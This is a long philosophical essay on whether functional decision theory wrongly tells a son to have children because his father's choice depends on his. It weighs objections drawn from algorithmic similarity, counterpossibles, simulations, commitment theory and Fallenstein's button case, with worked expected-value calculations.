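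The first commenter under the post preferred the other explanation, that natural selection shaped what people want and left the way they make decisions more or less ordinary. Parents, on this explanation, care for their children because they value their children's welfare. Schwarz makes the same suggestion about other cases that seem to favour FDT. If he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care what happens to others.

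The two explanations differ in what they predict would make a parent stop caring for a child. Suppose a mother learns that her own parents abandoned her and that strangers raised her for pay. If she were purely self-interested and cared for her child only because her parents' care had depended on the same rule, she would no longer have a reason to continue. Real parents do not seem to respond like this. They also worry about children they cannot help, which is puzzling if they value only themselves but easy to understand if they value the children. The self-interested explanation doesn't look simpler once we count the hidden reasoning about her own parents that it attributes to a mother caring for her child.

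Even if SilasBarta is right about parental care, deciding to have children is different. A baby who needs care already exists and will die without it, so the comparison with a hitchhiker in the desert is fairly good. When a couple are deciding whether to conceive, no child yet exists who needs care. Parental love does not settle their decision either, because a man may be sure that he would love any child he had and also sure that he would be happier if he never had one.

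Selection acted on parental care in every generation, because somebody kept each of our ancestors alive through infancy. It could act on deliberate decisions to have children only where people made them, and for most of the past sex produced children without any such decision. A father and son may therefore share an inherited tendency to look after babies but not one that affects how they decide whether to have them. If selection had given both men a strong desire for children, the son would not expect children to make him miserable, so neither man would be in Schwarz's situation.

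### When two people compute the same function

If a father did think over whether to procreate, FDT treats his choice as depending on his son's only if the two compute the same function. Levinstein and Soares note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of "algorithmic similarity", which they do not supply.

Procreation badly needs a theory of which differences between two agents can be ignored when deciding whether one's choice depends on the other's. FDT's function takes in an agent's probabilities, model of the world and observations, and these are never quite the same for a father and his son, who have different wives and salaries, for instance. Two identical calculators do not constrain each other's outputs if one is adding 6288 and 1048 and the other 6288 and 1049. Taken strictly, then, no real father's choice depends on his son's.

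MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in the foreign country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them.

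With fathers and sons, the choice of labels can change the verdict, even if the calculators' difference is only a relabelling and anyone who knew the rule for the minus sign could read one's answers off the other. Suppose a man had children in 1960 because everyone expected it of him. We could label his output "have children" or "do what people expect". His son also does what people expect, but lives among friends who expect him to stay childless. If the son refuses children, his output differs from his father's under the first label but matches it under the second.

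MacAskill also points out that someone can predict an agent well without running anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, a predictor only needs to know where a player comes from. FDT would then treat the link as a mere correlation and recommend taking two boxes. Most of the resemblance between parents and children is probably a correlation of this kind, since they tend to share a religion, a country and an income as well as genes.

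Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories who commented on MacAskill's draft, thinks such cases may contain a little real dependence. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why one of them takes two boxes. If she imagines her reasoning leading her to take one box instead, she should perhaps imagine the other readers changing too, but not the remaining 90%. That change may be too small to alter the prediction. Similarly, a father and son might share a maxim about duty or happiness. If the son imagines that maxim leading to a different conclusion, his father's decision changes only if the maxim determined it.

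MacAskill's related complaint is that FDT draws a sharp line where the world has none. If we gradually made a mere physical cause, such as the lesion, more like a predictor, at some point a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation. Demski answers that every theory that compares expected values has such points, because a tiny change can always make one option overtake another. The answer is fair. Even in Procreation with Heighn's numbers, FDT's recommendation switches when the dependence passes 0.909, which is not odd. But FDT lacks a way to measure the dependence.

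*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), by the blogger omnizoid, looks for an account of when one choice depends on another and concludes that there is none. The obvious candidate is correlation, where the agent asks what she would expect to find if she learned that her algorithm gave a certain output. But that turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, and it recommends not smoking in the lesion case, which FDT's defenders regard as a mistake. She could instead count only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. But suppose an algorithm checks people for the lesion and makes those who have it both sicker and more inclined to smoke. Her choice is now correlated with that algorithm's output, so the revised theory again recommends not smoking.

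Omnizoid infers that the measure cannot be correlation between decisions, and it cannot be general resemblance either, because whether two people make similar jokes should not matter. For a father and son, the measure would have to isolate their shared reasoning from everything else that makes them alike, and nobody has said how to do this.

Omnizoid adds a puzzle based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FDT recommends cooperating with someone who runs the same algorithm. Now suppose that your opponent has been psychologically identical to you up to this point and defects. If you defect too, you are running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you are running different ones, so you should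 have defected. (Omnizoid means this as a puzzle about what you have most reason to do given all the facts, including ones you don't know.)

In the procreation case, the father had a child. If the son refuses to have children, the two men gave different outputs to the same problem, so they did not run the same algorithm and his refusal did not put his own existence at risk. If he has children, the outputs match and the men may well have run the same algorithm. Either choice is therefore right according to FDT, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma either choice is wrong. A defender of FDT could reply that two people run the same algorithm if they would agree apart from occasional slips, so one disagreement does not show that their algorithms differ. We would then need to know what counts as a slip.

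### Supposing that the function gives another output

Even if the father and son compute the same function, the son still has to work out what would have happened if that function had given a different output. Omnizoid thinks that such questions have no answer even for close relatives. For example, there would be no answer to whether a slightly different function in one's brother's head would also have changed if one's own function had an impossible output. MacAskill has a related worry about supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rest on mathematics, so the closest world in which the sum is different might have no atoms, and therefore no fathers.

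Besides the danger that a false mathematical supposition implies everything, Schwarz has two more specific worries, one of which is about probability. An agent who supposes that her function gives a different output should presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic. But elementary arithmetic implies that the function gives its actual output, and someone with coherent probabilities is certain of whatever follows from her certainties. She would therefore have to be certain of both outputs at once. That would break the rules of probability, and it isn't clear that she could still calculate an expected utility.

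Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, responds to this by distinguishing the logical words a theorist uses to describe an agent from the ones the agent uses in her own thinking. An agent might suppose something of the form "A and not A" and give it a probability of 1. The theorist can record this without breaking any rules by treating the agent's "not" as a word whose meaning has shifted, and keeping a separate "not" with its usual meaning for stating the laws of probability. On this account, supposing the impossible means considering other ways of interpreting one's own words.

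This handles the probabilities but doesn't settle what the son should imagine about his father. If he interprets "FDT" as a name for a rule that recommends against children, he could imagine a father who followed that rule and stayed childless, or a father who did exactly what his real father did. Kocurek admits that which interpretations are reasonable depends on context, so that the problem of counterpossibles "lingers". Demski mentions another partial solution, logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. Demski says it has so far produced suppositions closer to EDT's than to the ones FDT needs.

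Schwarz's other worry matters more for Procreation. A supposition about what FDT outputs for a problem applies at every place and time, unlike a supposition about a particular event such as a match being struck, and it is unclear what else should change with it. Suppose FDT actually gives one answer to the son's problem and another to a slightly different problem. When the son imagines a different answer to his own problem, may he keep the other answer fixed?

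If he may, then a father whose problem was even slightly different is unaffected, and the argument applies to almost no real father. If he may not, then FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem, which Schwarz presents as an unwelcome result. Unless the story makes the two problems identical, Procreation works only if FDT has this unwelcome result.

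Kocurek also argues that most people can avoid counterpossibles. "My decision function" may mean the particular function I use, or it may mean whichever function I use. I might have used a different function, so in the second sense my function could have given a different output. An agent needs the impossible supposition only if she is certain which function she uses, and would remain certain whatever its output. Kocurek thinks few people are in this position. Someone might reach it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming completely convinced of a decision theory. It may be more common among artificial agents that can read their own source code, and Kocurek notes that FDT was originally developed with such agents in mind.

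According to Kocurek, the ordinary supposition still gives the answers that FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. It does not give FDT's usual answer in Procreation, because the father would still have used his own function whatever function the son used. The same is true of the more modest supposition that Schwarz suggested. So for anyone who is unsure how he makes decisions, Kocurek's repair removes both the counterpossible and Schwarz's objection.

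FDT's defenders may not want the repair, however. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares explaining why they rejected something like it. They argue that an agent cannot just imagine using another function, because she must also imagine that everyone who predicts her own function predicts it as if it behaved like the other one. The same goes for a twin in the prisoner's dilemma who came to think like her independently. If she had used a different function, the twin would still have used the original one, so the ordinary supposition gives her no reason to cooperate. A defender who wants her to cooperate anyway has to keep the counterpossible. But then, if a father independently computed the same function as his son, his choice depends on his son's as much as the twin's depends on hers.

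### How strong the dependence could be

For an ordinary son, one can roughly guess how much his father's choice depends on his own. Suppose there is a one-half chance that his father deliberately decided whether to have children, a one-in-ten chance that a father who did so expected them to make him miserable, and a one-in-five chance that such a father reasoned enough like his son for the son's conclusion to carry over. All three figures are made up, and the last is probably too high. Multiplied together, they give a dependence of 1%. If a father who reasoned differently would have had children anyway, FDT then recommends having children only when they would take away less than 1% of the value of the son's life, whereas on Heighn's numbers they take away 90%.

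The son has other ancestors, and he would not exist if any of them had refused to have children. If each of his two parents and four grandparents had the same 1% chance of sharing his reasoning, and the six are independent, the chance that at least one of them did is just under 6%. Ten generations include more than 2,000 ancestors, and a chance of only one in ten thousand for each would give a combined chance of more than 18%. This is the part of the Azathoth argument that still holds, but it is hard to know whether even that small chance is right for distant ancestors. A weaver in 1700 had no reliable contraception, expected his children to support him in old age and may have believed that God had told him to have them. His problem was so unlike the son's that the chance he shared the son's reasoning may be zero.

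The dependence could be much stronger in an unusual family. Suppose the father was convinced of FDT, dreaded children for the same reasons as his son, and worked through the same considerations before having one. Anyone who thinks an agent's choice settles what her independent twin does should accept that this father's choice depends on his son's, perhaps with a probability of 95% or more. Such a father may never have existed, but Schwarz's objection requires only that he be possible.

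## Whether one may take one's own existence as given

Even a son whose father reasoned exactly as he does knows that he was born, but under FDT he cannot use that fact when deciding whether to have children. He is supposed to have them because refusing would have put his own existence at risk, yet he is as sure that he exists as he is of anything. Someone can therefore accept everything FDT assumes about fathers and sons and still reject the Procreation argument, on the ground that the son's existence is no longer at risk.

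*You're in Newcomb's Box*, the 2011 post behind the Azathoth argument, opens with a case that isolates this issue. It has a god who really does predict people instead of a father, and the loss of $100 instead of a miserable life.

### Prometheus's embryos

Omega, a wise and trustworthy being, offers a woman two boxes, each containing $100. She may take both or only Box B, and her choice will have no other consequences. Omega then tells her that she came from one of many blueprints for human embryos that belonged to a god called Prometheus. He created an embryo and implanted it in a human mother if he guessed that it would grow into someone who would take only Box B in this situation. He filed away the blueprints for those he guessed would take both. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

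Both boxes are full whatever Prometheus guessed, so his guess affected only whether she exists. The post's author expects that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem will gladly take one here too, "logic-ing themselves into existence". FDT also recommends taking one box if Prometheus worked out how the grown woman would reason. If he instead looked for a gene that tends to go with taking one box, the case is like the smoking lesion problem, as one commenter pointed out, and FDT recommends taking both.

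Suppose he did work out her reasoning. Suppose also that he looked at 1,000 blueprints for people who would take only Box B and 1,000 for people who would take both, and guessed right 99% of the time. He then created 990 of the first group and 10 of the second:

P(approved | would take only B) = 0.99

P(approved | would take both) = 0.01

These are the probabilities FDT uses. But the woman knows that she is one of the 1,000 people he created, and he approved all of them:

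P(approved | exists and takes only B) = 1

P(approved | exists and takes both) = 1

Given that she exists, her choice is no evidence of whether Prometheus approved her, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. CDT does too, because nothing she does now can affect his decision. One commenter applied the same reasoning to real parents. Even if children choose as their parents did 95% of the time, anyone who exists can be certain what her parents chose, so the 5% who choose differently lose nothing by it.

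The woman still learns something from her choice. Before deciding, she should be 99% sure that she will take only Box B, because 990 of the 1,000 people Prometheus created do so. If she takes both, she learns that she is one of his ten mistakes. This may surprise her, but it doesn't threaten her existence.

### The same argument with a million dollars

Several commenters replied that by this reasoning she should also take both transparent boxes when she can see a million dollars in one of them. Once she knows that box is full, her choice gives no evidence about its contents either, yet people who reason this way nearly always find it empty. So someone who would leave the visible $1,000 behind cannot defend taking both of Prometheus's boxes merely by saying that she already knows what he did.

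The reply doesn't work against someone who takes both boxes in both cases, as Schwarz would, but it challenges people who want to treat the cases differently. One participant who had argued for taking both boxes later decided that taking only one is right when the boxes are transparent, but added that a real person would find this hard to do.

Another commenter argued that the cases differ because the transparent boxes require an impossible commitment. To get the million, the player must commit to taking only Box B even if it is empty, and she does this so that it will not be empty. But only some versions of the problem require this commitment. In Drescher's version, the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing two full boxes, so she can take the $1,000 from the other box whenever B is empty and lose nothing.

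A better reason for separating the cases is that nobody ever sees the bad outcome in Prometheus's game. Someone who loses with the transparent boxes sees an empty box and can wish she were a different sort of person. Everyone who plays Prometheus's game exists, and those who take both boxes leave with $200 while the others leave with $100. One commenter noted that the usual way to persuade people to take one box is to point out who gets rich, but we cannot observe the people Prometheus never created. Another suggested covering the transparent Box B with a tea-cosy before looking inside, which would serve the same purpose as the blindfold that an EDT agent would pay for. A player in Prometheus's game cannot do the same, because she already knows that she exists.

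That makes the argument for taking one box less persuasive but doesn't refute it. The 990 blueprints in the file are as real as an empty box, even if nobody but Prometheus ever looks at them. If she thinks it matters how her rule does across all the situations it affected, she has no obvious reason to leave out the ones with no witnesses.

A third commenter tried to show that even an updateless rule recommends both boxes. They argued that the rule should do what is best for every copy of the agent, in any possible world, who faces this choice. All these copies exist, so taking both boxes gives each of them $200 instead of $100, and the copies that Prometheus never created stay uncreated whatever the others do. The commenter soon had doubts, because the same reasoning seems to favor two boxes in Newcomb's problem. The doubts were justified because the calculation takes as given which copies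 exist, whereas an updateless rule allows the choice to settle how many there are. Of 1,000 possible women, 990 exist with $100 each if they all take only Box B, but ten exist with $200 each if they all take both.

### Being the maker's simulation

The argument for two boxes assumes that the woman knows she is the person Prometheus created. But he may have made his prediction by running a simulation of her, detailed enough to have experiences just like hers. In that case she might be the simulation, and Prometheus might be waiting to see what she does.

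Neal argues this way about Newcomb's original problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, put numbers on the same idea. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation and that she is the real player. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the other player's box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. For a CDT agent, taking one box is therefore better by

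0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

In Prometheus's game, even a slight suspicion is enough. Let s be the probability that she is the simulation, and V the value she puts on the real woman's existence. Taking only Box B is better if

s × V > (1 − s) × $100

If V is $1,000,000, this holds whenever s is more than about one in ten thousand. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or guess at random. Philosophers disagree about how the agent should then divide her belief between the possibilities, but the two main rules give probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3 that she is the simulation, and either would be thousands of times higher than the threshold here.

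One commenter who had defended taking both boxes agreed that this changes the problem, but pointed out that nothing in the original story suggests a simulation. The commenter also didn't mind the thought of someone switching the simulation off.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, omnizoid gives two answers to this kind of reply. First, we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so the woman, who is conscious, knows that she is not the simulation. Second, problems like these usually assume a self-interested agent, and a self-interested simulation would care about what happens to itself, not to a similar person in the outside world.

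The second answer applies especially to Prometheus's game. His simulation presumably ends whichever boxes it takes, and if it takes only Box B, somebody else gets to live. The V in the formula is therefore the value that one mind puts on another's life. It may be very high for someone who would regard the real woman as her own continuation and near zero for someone who would regard her as a stranger.

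Against the first answer, Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify even with a prediction that involves no literal simulation. Which things she might be should perhaps depend only on how they behave, and the prediction is certain to match what she does. A policy is ex ante optimal if it is the best one to adopt before the problem begins, counting everything that varies with it. They show that, on this approach, there are always self-locating beliefs under which CDT permits the ex ante optimal policy, as long as the behavior of the things that depend on the agent varies smoothly with her policy.

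This shows which beliefs would make a CDT agent act as though she had chosen the best policy in advance, but not that those beliefs are true. If Prometheus's prediction is a line in a notebook, the woman can rule out being that line by noticing that she is thinking.

### Father or son

Two men in Procreation face the same choice, though the case involves no simulation. If the chooser did not know which of the two he was, CDT could give him a reason to have children.

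Imagine that he has lost his memory. He knows only that he is either the father or the son, and that both reason as he does. Suppose also that he cares how the son's life goes, whichever man he is, and that the son's life is worth 10,000,000 without children and 9,100,000 with them. If he is the father, having a child brings about a life worth 9,100,000, since the son will reason as he does and have children too. If he is the son, having a child costs him 900,000. At even odds, having children is better by

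0.5 × 9,100,000 − 0.5 × 900,000 = 4,100,000

This is an ordinary causal reason, because a father's decision really does bring his son into existence.

Heighn's values, 1,000,000 without children and 100,000 with them, give a stranger result. The same calculation now comes to 50,000 − 450,000, so the man should refuse. But if both men refuse, there is no son, and he can work out that he must be the father. As the father he should have a child, who would then refuse in turn and be happy. Whichever answer he settles on, he has reason to switch. He does best by leaving it to chance. If each man independently has children with probability c, the average value of the son's life, counting it as 0 if he is never born, is

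c × [c × 100,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000,000]

This reaches its maximum of about 278,000 when c is 5/9. If he cannot randomise, CDT gives him no stable recommendation. Cooper and colleagues let their agents randomise partly because the version of CDT they study works badly when they can't.

The man in Schwarz's story remembers his father and knows what year it is, so he knows he is the son. The probability that he is the father is then zero, and having children only leaves him 900,000 worse off. To recover the causal reason to have children, he would have to think he might be his father despite everything he knows about himself. Cooper and colleagues do consider beliefs of this kind, because otherwise even twins with differently colored shoes, who differ far less than a father and son, could tell themselves apart, and CDT might no longer permit the best joint policy.

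In any case, amnesia would not give the man a causal reason to have a child if he cared only about himself. If he turned out to be the father, he would already have been born, and having a child would make him miserable only to give someone else a life. The causal reason is therefore the familiar one that the child's life would be worth living. Schwarz's man instead wants to have been born himself, and uncertainty about which man he is does not turn that into a causal reason.

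### A merely hypothetical self

Another reply does not rely on simulations. In May 2020, a commenter on Schwarz's post pointed him to a defence of FDT by the LessWrong user dxu, who argued that outcomes sometimes depend on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. This happens even in everyday life. A bank may refuse a man a loan because he would not have repaid it, and it may be right even though he never gets the money.

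dxu goes further and argues that one can describe such a situation from the point of view of the hypothetical agent. A man who finds himself facing a blackmailer shouldn't assume that he is the real version of himself. If he pays, he is almost certainly real. If he refuses, he is very likely a counterfactual version, living in a situation that the blackmailer foresaw and avoided. His decision about whether to pay settles which of the two he is.

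Schwarz answered, "I am sure that I am the real version of myself". He was equally sure that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see dxu's point, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

Schwarz's answer seems right about what the man should believe. A conscious simulation could wonder whether it is real and get the answer wrong, but the borrower who would have failed to repay his loan doesn't exist, so he can't wonder about anything. The blackmailed man therefore has nobody to mistake himself for, and no uncertainty of this kind to reason from.

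One can restate dxu's argument without the hypothetical person. The man's way of deciding determines what he does if someone blackmails him and also affects whether anyone tries, so he should choose the answer that does best overall. But this is just what updateless theories recommend, and it gives someone who thinks the man should start from what he knows no new reason to agree.

The reply is also less natural when existence is at stake. If the blackmailed man is merely hypothetical, his refusal benefits a real man, the one the blackmailer leaves alone. But if the man in Procreation is merely hypothetical and refuses to have children, no real version of him is enjoying a childless life. He can't refuse for the sake of his real self, so he would have to have children in order to *be* his real self, which makes sense only if he is unsure whether he is real.

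### Paying with a leg

Someone might leave Prometheus's second $100 behind just to be safe. In the comments on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, Aris Katsaris proposed a version with higher stakes. The choice is between a horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, and Prometheus creates only those he expects to choose the mutilation.

Katsaris would take the money. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, about ten thousand people will mutilate themselves for each one who doesn't, but Katsaris already knows which kind of person Katsaris is. The post's author admitted that this would probably have been a better example than natural selection. A later comment gave the example of a mother who had a child because she was 99.9% certain that the child would support the Boston Celtics. It would be absurd for someone who hates the team to support it in order to have been born, and worse to become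 a jihadist because the parents had hoped for one.

In 2026 omnizoid gave a version in which a predictor puts everyone in the world into a deep sleep and simulates each of them. He wakes only those he predicts will cut off a leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit, and he is right 99.9% of the time. Waking up is very good for them. A woman who woke thirty years ago now has to decide whether to cut off her leg.

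Let L be the value of a waking life with both legs and D the amount that cutting one off would take away, with never waking counting as 0. The two rules are worth:

Cut: 0.999 × (L − D)

Don't cut: 0.001 × L

FDT recommends that the woman cut off her leg unless losing it would destroy more than about 99.9% of the value of waking up. If the predictor were right only 70% of the time, the limit would still be about 57%. Omnizoid finds this crazy, because she is already awake and cutting off her leg cannot make that any more likely.

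The case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker. Someone who thinks the rescued hitchhiker should pay the $1,000 because her rule saved her life should also think the sleeper ought to cut off her leg, since each gives something up for a benefit she already has. Losing a leg is worse than losing $1,000, but a defender of FDT can answer that thirty or more years of life are worth a leg.

Still, the sleeper's case is the better test of FDT, because gratitude and honesty play no part in it. Nobody gains from the sleeper's leg, and she hasn't promised it to anyone. The only reason left for her to do it is the one FDT gives, and it's much harder to feel its pull.

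However, the sleepers existed before the predictor tested them, so the case is not quite about existence. In an earlier exchange, omnizoid discussed a version about creating agents and noted that a CDT agent lucky enough to exist would end up with "an extra leg". The difference between waking someone and creating her matters to the last defence of FDT, which is based on commitments.

### Committing in advance

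If the predictor had explained the rules to the sleepers before they fell asleep, binding themselves to cutting off a leg would have been rational even under CDT, provided they could do so and waking was worth the loss. The commitment would have come before the simulation and caused the predictor to wake them. Schwarz accepts this sort of reasoning for Newcomb's problem, though he doesn't count carrying out such a plan as making a decision.

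But people seldom learn the rules in advance. A more ambitious idea is to commit now to how one will act in classes of problems that one may never face. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and notes that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends it for Newcomb's problem. Commitment theory, proposed in 2026, extends it to every decision. Under this theory, each of us should commit, as soon as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

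Commitment theory is meant to give the same recommendations as FDT while making weaker claims about them. A commitment theorist can agree with Schwarz and omnizoid that cutting off the leg is irrational at the time, because commitment theory is about when to make one's later self act irrationally, whereas decision theory is about which choices are rational. A woman who made the general commitment at twenty and fell asleep at thirty would cut off her leg at sixty out of loyalty to her younger self, which is easier to understand than cutting it off in order to have woken up.

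Schwarz doubts that committing in advance helps even in ordinary cases. He imagines a demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who has committed to taking one box in that problem gets $1,000 from this demon, while someone disposed to take both gets $1,001,000. Schwarz says we can't tell which commitment is better without knowing which demon we are more likely to meet. One reader objected that in real life many people reward trustworthiness and very few punish it. That seems a fair answer about dealings with other people, but we can't learn much from experience about what gods who design embryos would reward.

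### Commitments before birth

Commitment theory handles the sleepers because their commitment can influence the predictor. But Prometheus read the woman's blueprint before she had a brain, and the father in Procreation made up his mind before his son existed. No commitment the woman or the son makes, however early in life, can influence Prometheus's reading or the father's decision.

Cooper and colleagues make the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is based on the agent's genes. Once she is born, a commitment to take one box has no causal effect on the prediction, so CDT still recommends taking both. CDT would favor the commitment only if she chose before she was born and could alter her own genes.

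Suppose the woman in Prometheus's game considers making the general commitment at twenty, before Omega has told her anything. She can foresee that it will help her with future predictors but cannot help her with anyone who made his predictions before she was born, because she already exists. If she can choose the terms, she should exclude those earlier predictors. Commitment theory then agrees with FDT about the sleepers but disagrees with it about Prometheus and Procreation. Its defenders assume that hardly anyone has had an accurate predictor before making the commitment. This is plausible in real life, but Prometheus is such a predictor by stipulation.

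She might include these cases anyway if she could make only a simple, sweeping commitment, because meeting Prometheus is unlikely and would cost her only $100. But including them would be a side effect of a commitment that benefits her in other cases, and she would be right to regret it if she did meet Prometheus.

A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* raised the difficulty in 2011. The commenter could commit to honoring every favorable bet, including bets made by someone else on the commenter's behalf. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, the person who pays after losing the toss would have collected if the coin had landed the other way. But the commenter saw no point in committing to honor one's own non-existence, because no alternative self would exist to keep the other side of the bargain.

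Another commenter argued that an agent with a consistent decision theory takes one box because she would have committed to doing so if she could have chosen before Prometheus settled whether she would exist. But nobody made this commitment. The sleeper who cuts off her leg is being loyal to her earlier self, who went to bed thirty years before, whereas the woman in Prometheus's game has no earlier self to be loyal to. If we tell her to act as though she had one, we are asking her to ignore her knowledge that she exists, and the dispute was about whether she may use that knowledge.

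It is also unclear what this imaginary earlier self would choose. Suppose Prometheus has a brother, Epimetheus, who creates only people who would take both boxes when Omega tells them the story about Prometheus. Someone choosing her character before birth, without knowing which brother had her blueprint, would have as much reason to be a person who takes both boxes as one who takes only B. She could choose only if she knew who was more likely to be making people.

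In Procreation, the chooser knows that their maker is their father. But the father makes no predictions, so even a commitment the chooser made before birth would not have changed his decision.

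## How to update beliefs when a choice affects who exists

Critics of Procreation think FDT goes wrong by not letting the son use his knowledge that he exists. In February 2014, Benja Fallenstein published a case on LessWrong in which an agent goes wrong by using similar knowledge. Fallenstein also wrote three rules as formulas, so one can calculate what each recommends.

### The button

A woman wakes up in the year 2100. Omega, the trustworthy being from Prometheus's game, tells her that it put her and some friends to sleep in 2014, and hands her a button. Pressing it will cost her a dollar and do nothing else. Omega had one of two reasons for giving it to her. Either humanity has survived and Omega predicted that she would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she would not. In any other case, Omega would still have woken her but would have kept the button. (Pressing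 originally led to death by torture. After a reader complained, Fallenstein apologized and agreed that paying $1 would have made the same point.)

It seems obvious that she shouldn't press, because Omega's prediction affected only whether she would get a button, not whether humanity survived. But her choice is strong evidence about whether it did. If she presses, Omega almost certainly foresaw it, so humanity almost certainly survived. If she refuses, humanity is almost certainly gone, so paying a dollar to press seems worthwhile.

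One reader thought that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem ought to press the button. Another replied that the two cases look different when considered before either scenario begins. Committing in advance to take one box gets the predictor to put money in it, whereas committing to press saves nobody and only affects when Omega hands over the button.

Fallenstein treats the button as a case in which the agent can influence whether she exists. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Omega wakes her whatever happens. Her choice affects whether anybody is ever in her present situation, awake and holding the button.

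### Three rules

Let w be a way the world might be, P(w) its prior probability and π the agent's policy. U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if she follows π. Fallenstein adds a function m(w, π), which is 1 if someone in w is consciously in the agent's situation when the policy is π, and 0 if nobody is. Each rule tells her to choose the policy with the highest score:

Naive Bayesian: Σ P(w) · m(w, π) · U(w, π) / Σ P(w) · m(w, π)

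Pseudo-Bayesian: Σ P(w) · m(w, π) · U(w, π)

Simple updateless: Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

The naive Bayesian rule, the most literal way to update, excludes every world in which nobody holds the button and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Who holds a button depends on the policy, so the rule excludes different worlds for different policies. The pseudo-Bayesian rule keeps every world at its prior probability and assigns a value of 0 to those without a button-holder. The simple updateless rule does not use m. *SUDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) had already introduced this rule as a toy version of Dai's procedure, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) later discussed the underlying idea as policy selection.

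Suppose that survival and extinction start out equally likely, Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time, humanity's survival is worth 1,000 to the woman, and pressing costs her 1. There are then four possible worlds:

| Humanity | Omega's prediction | Prior | If she would press | If she would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survived | right | 0.495 | button, 999 | no button, 1,000 |
| survived | wrong | 0.005 | no button, 1,000 | button, 1,000 |
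| died out | right | 0.495 | no button, 0 | button, 0 |
| died out | wrong | 0.005 | button, −1 | no button, 0 |

The naive Bayesian rule uses only the cells with a button. These have a total probability of 0.5 whether she would press or refuse, but humanity's survival accounts for 99% of that probability if she would press and only 1% if she would refuse.

Press: 0.99 × 999 + 0.01 × (−1) = 989

Refuse: 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

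The simple updateless rule uses all four rows. Humanity survives half the time under either policy, which is worth 500 in expectation. A woman who would press also loses 1 in the half of cases where she gets the button, so pressing scores 499.5 and refusing scores 500. She therefore refuses. The difference of 0.5 comes entirely from the possible loss of 1, which is the only thing her choice affects.

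### Not caring about worlds without oneself

The pseudo-Bayesian rule gives 494.5 for pressing and 5 for refusing, half the naive Bayesian scores. The naive rule divides by the probability that somebody holds the button, which is 0.5 under both policies, so the two rules rank the policies the same way. They always agree when m doesn't depend on the policy, as in ordinary problems where nothing the agent decides could have stopped her from being in her situation. In the button case m does depend on the policy, but the probability that somebody holds the button happens to be the same under both.

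Fallenstein imagines how someone who followed the pseudo-Bayesian rule might think. This person thinks she can't influence whether humanity survives but can influence whether she is real or merely possible, and she doesn't care what happens to humanity if she isn't real. So she presses, in order to be real only where things went well.

This makes sense if those are her actual preferences. But they would be very strange, because a world without the button still contains a woman who was exactly like her until a moment ago, and she would have to be indifferent to that woman's future as well as to humanity's.

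A reader of *SUDT* had made the milder suggestion that people care more about their own lives than about those of their counterparts in other possible worlds, and that someone who cares nothing for worlds she isn't in can reasonably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Fallenstein agreed that a person's values are part of the decision problem and that a decision theory shouldn't correct them. But Fallenstein would still care about the real world after learning that it didn't contain Fallenstein. And if the indifference is only a way to imitate ordinary updating, it requires a utility for not existing, which ordinary updating never uses.

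Dai, who invented the procedure, was less sure that an updateless theory can leave an agent's selfishness unchanged. Both copies of an updateless agent would still value the first copy's welfare equally, but each copy of a selfish human would favor itself. Dai also asked about intermediate positions, where someone might care about a world without her, but less. She would pay $100 in counterfactual mugging if the other coin result would have earned her $10,000, but not if it would have earned her $101.

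Fallenstein also considered an update rule that excludes a world only if nobody would be in the agent's situation there under *any* policy. In the button case this rule excludes nothing, because each row of the table has a button in one column or the other. The woman therefore refuses. Fallenstein thought the rule ad hoc because the worlds it excludes depend on which options are listed. Adding an act that the agent would never choose could bring an excluded world back into the calculation.

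### The same rules in Procreation

Updating gives the sensible answer in Procreation, which is to stay childless, even though the button case looks like a good argument against updating. When we apply the rules from the button case to the man in Procreation, using Heighn's values and a 99% chance that his father's choice matches his own, the naive Bayesian rule favors staying childless because it excludes the worlds where he was never born. The updateless rule gives FDT's totals, 99,000 for having children and 10,000 for staying childless, so it favors having children. The pseudo-Bayesian rule does too, because a world without him already counts for 0 and multiplying by m changes nothing.

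| Rule | The button | Procreation |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | refuse | no children |
| EDT, naive Bayesian | press | no children |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | press | children |
| FDT, simple updateless | refuse | children |

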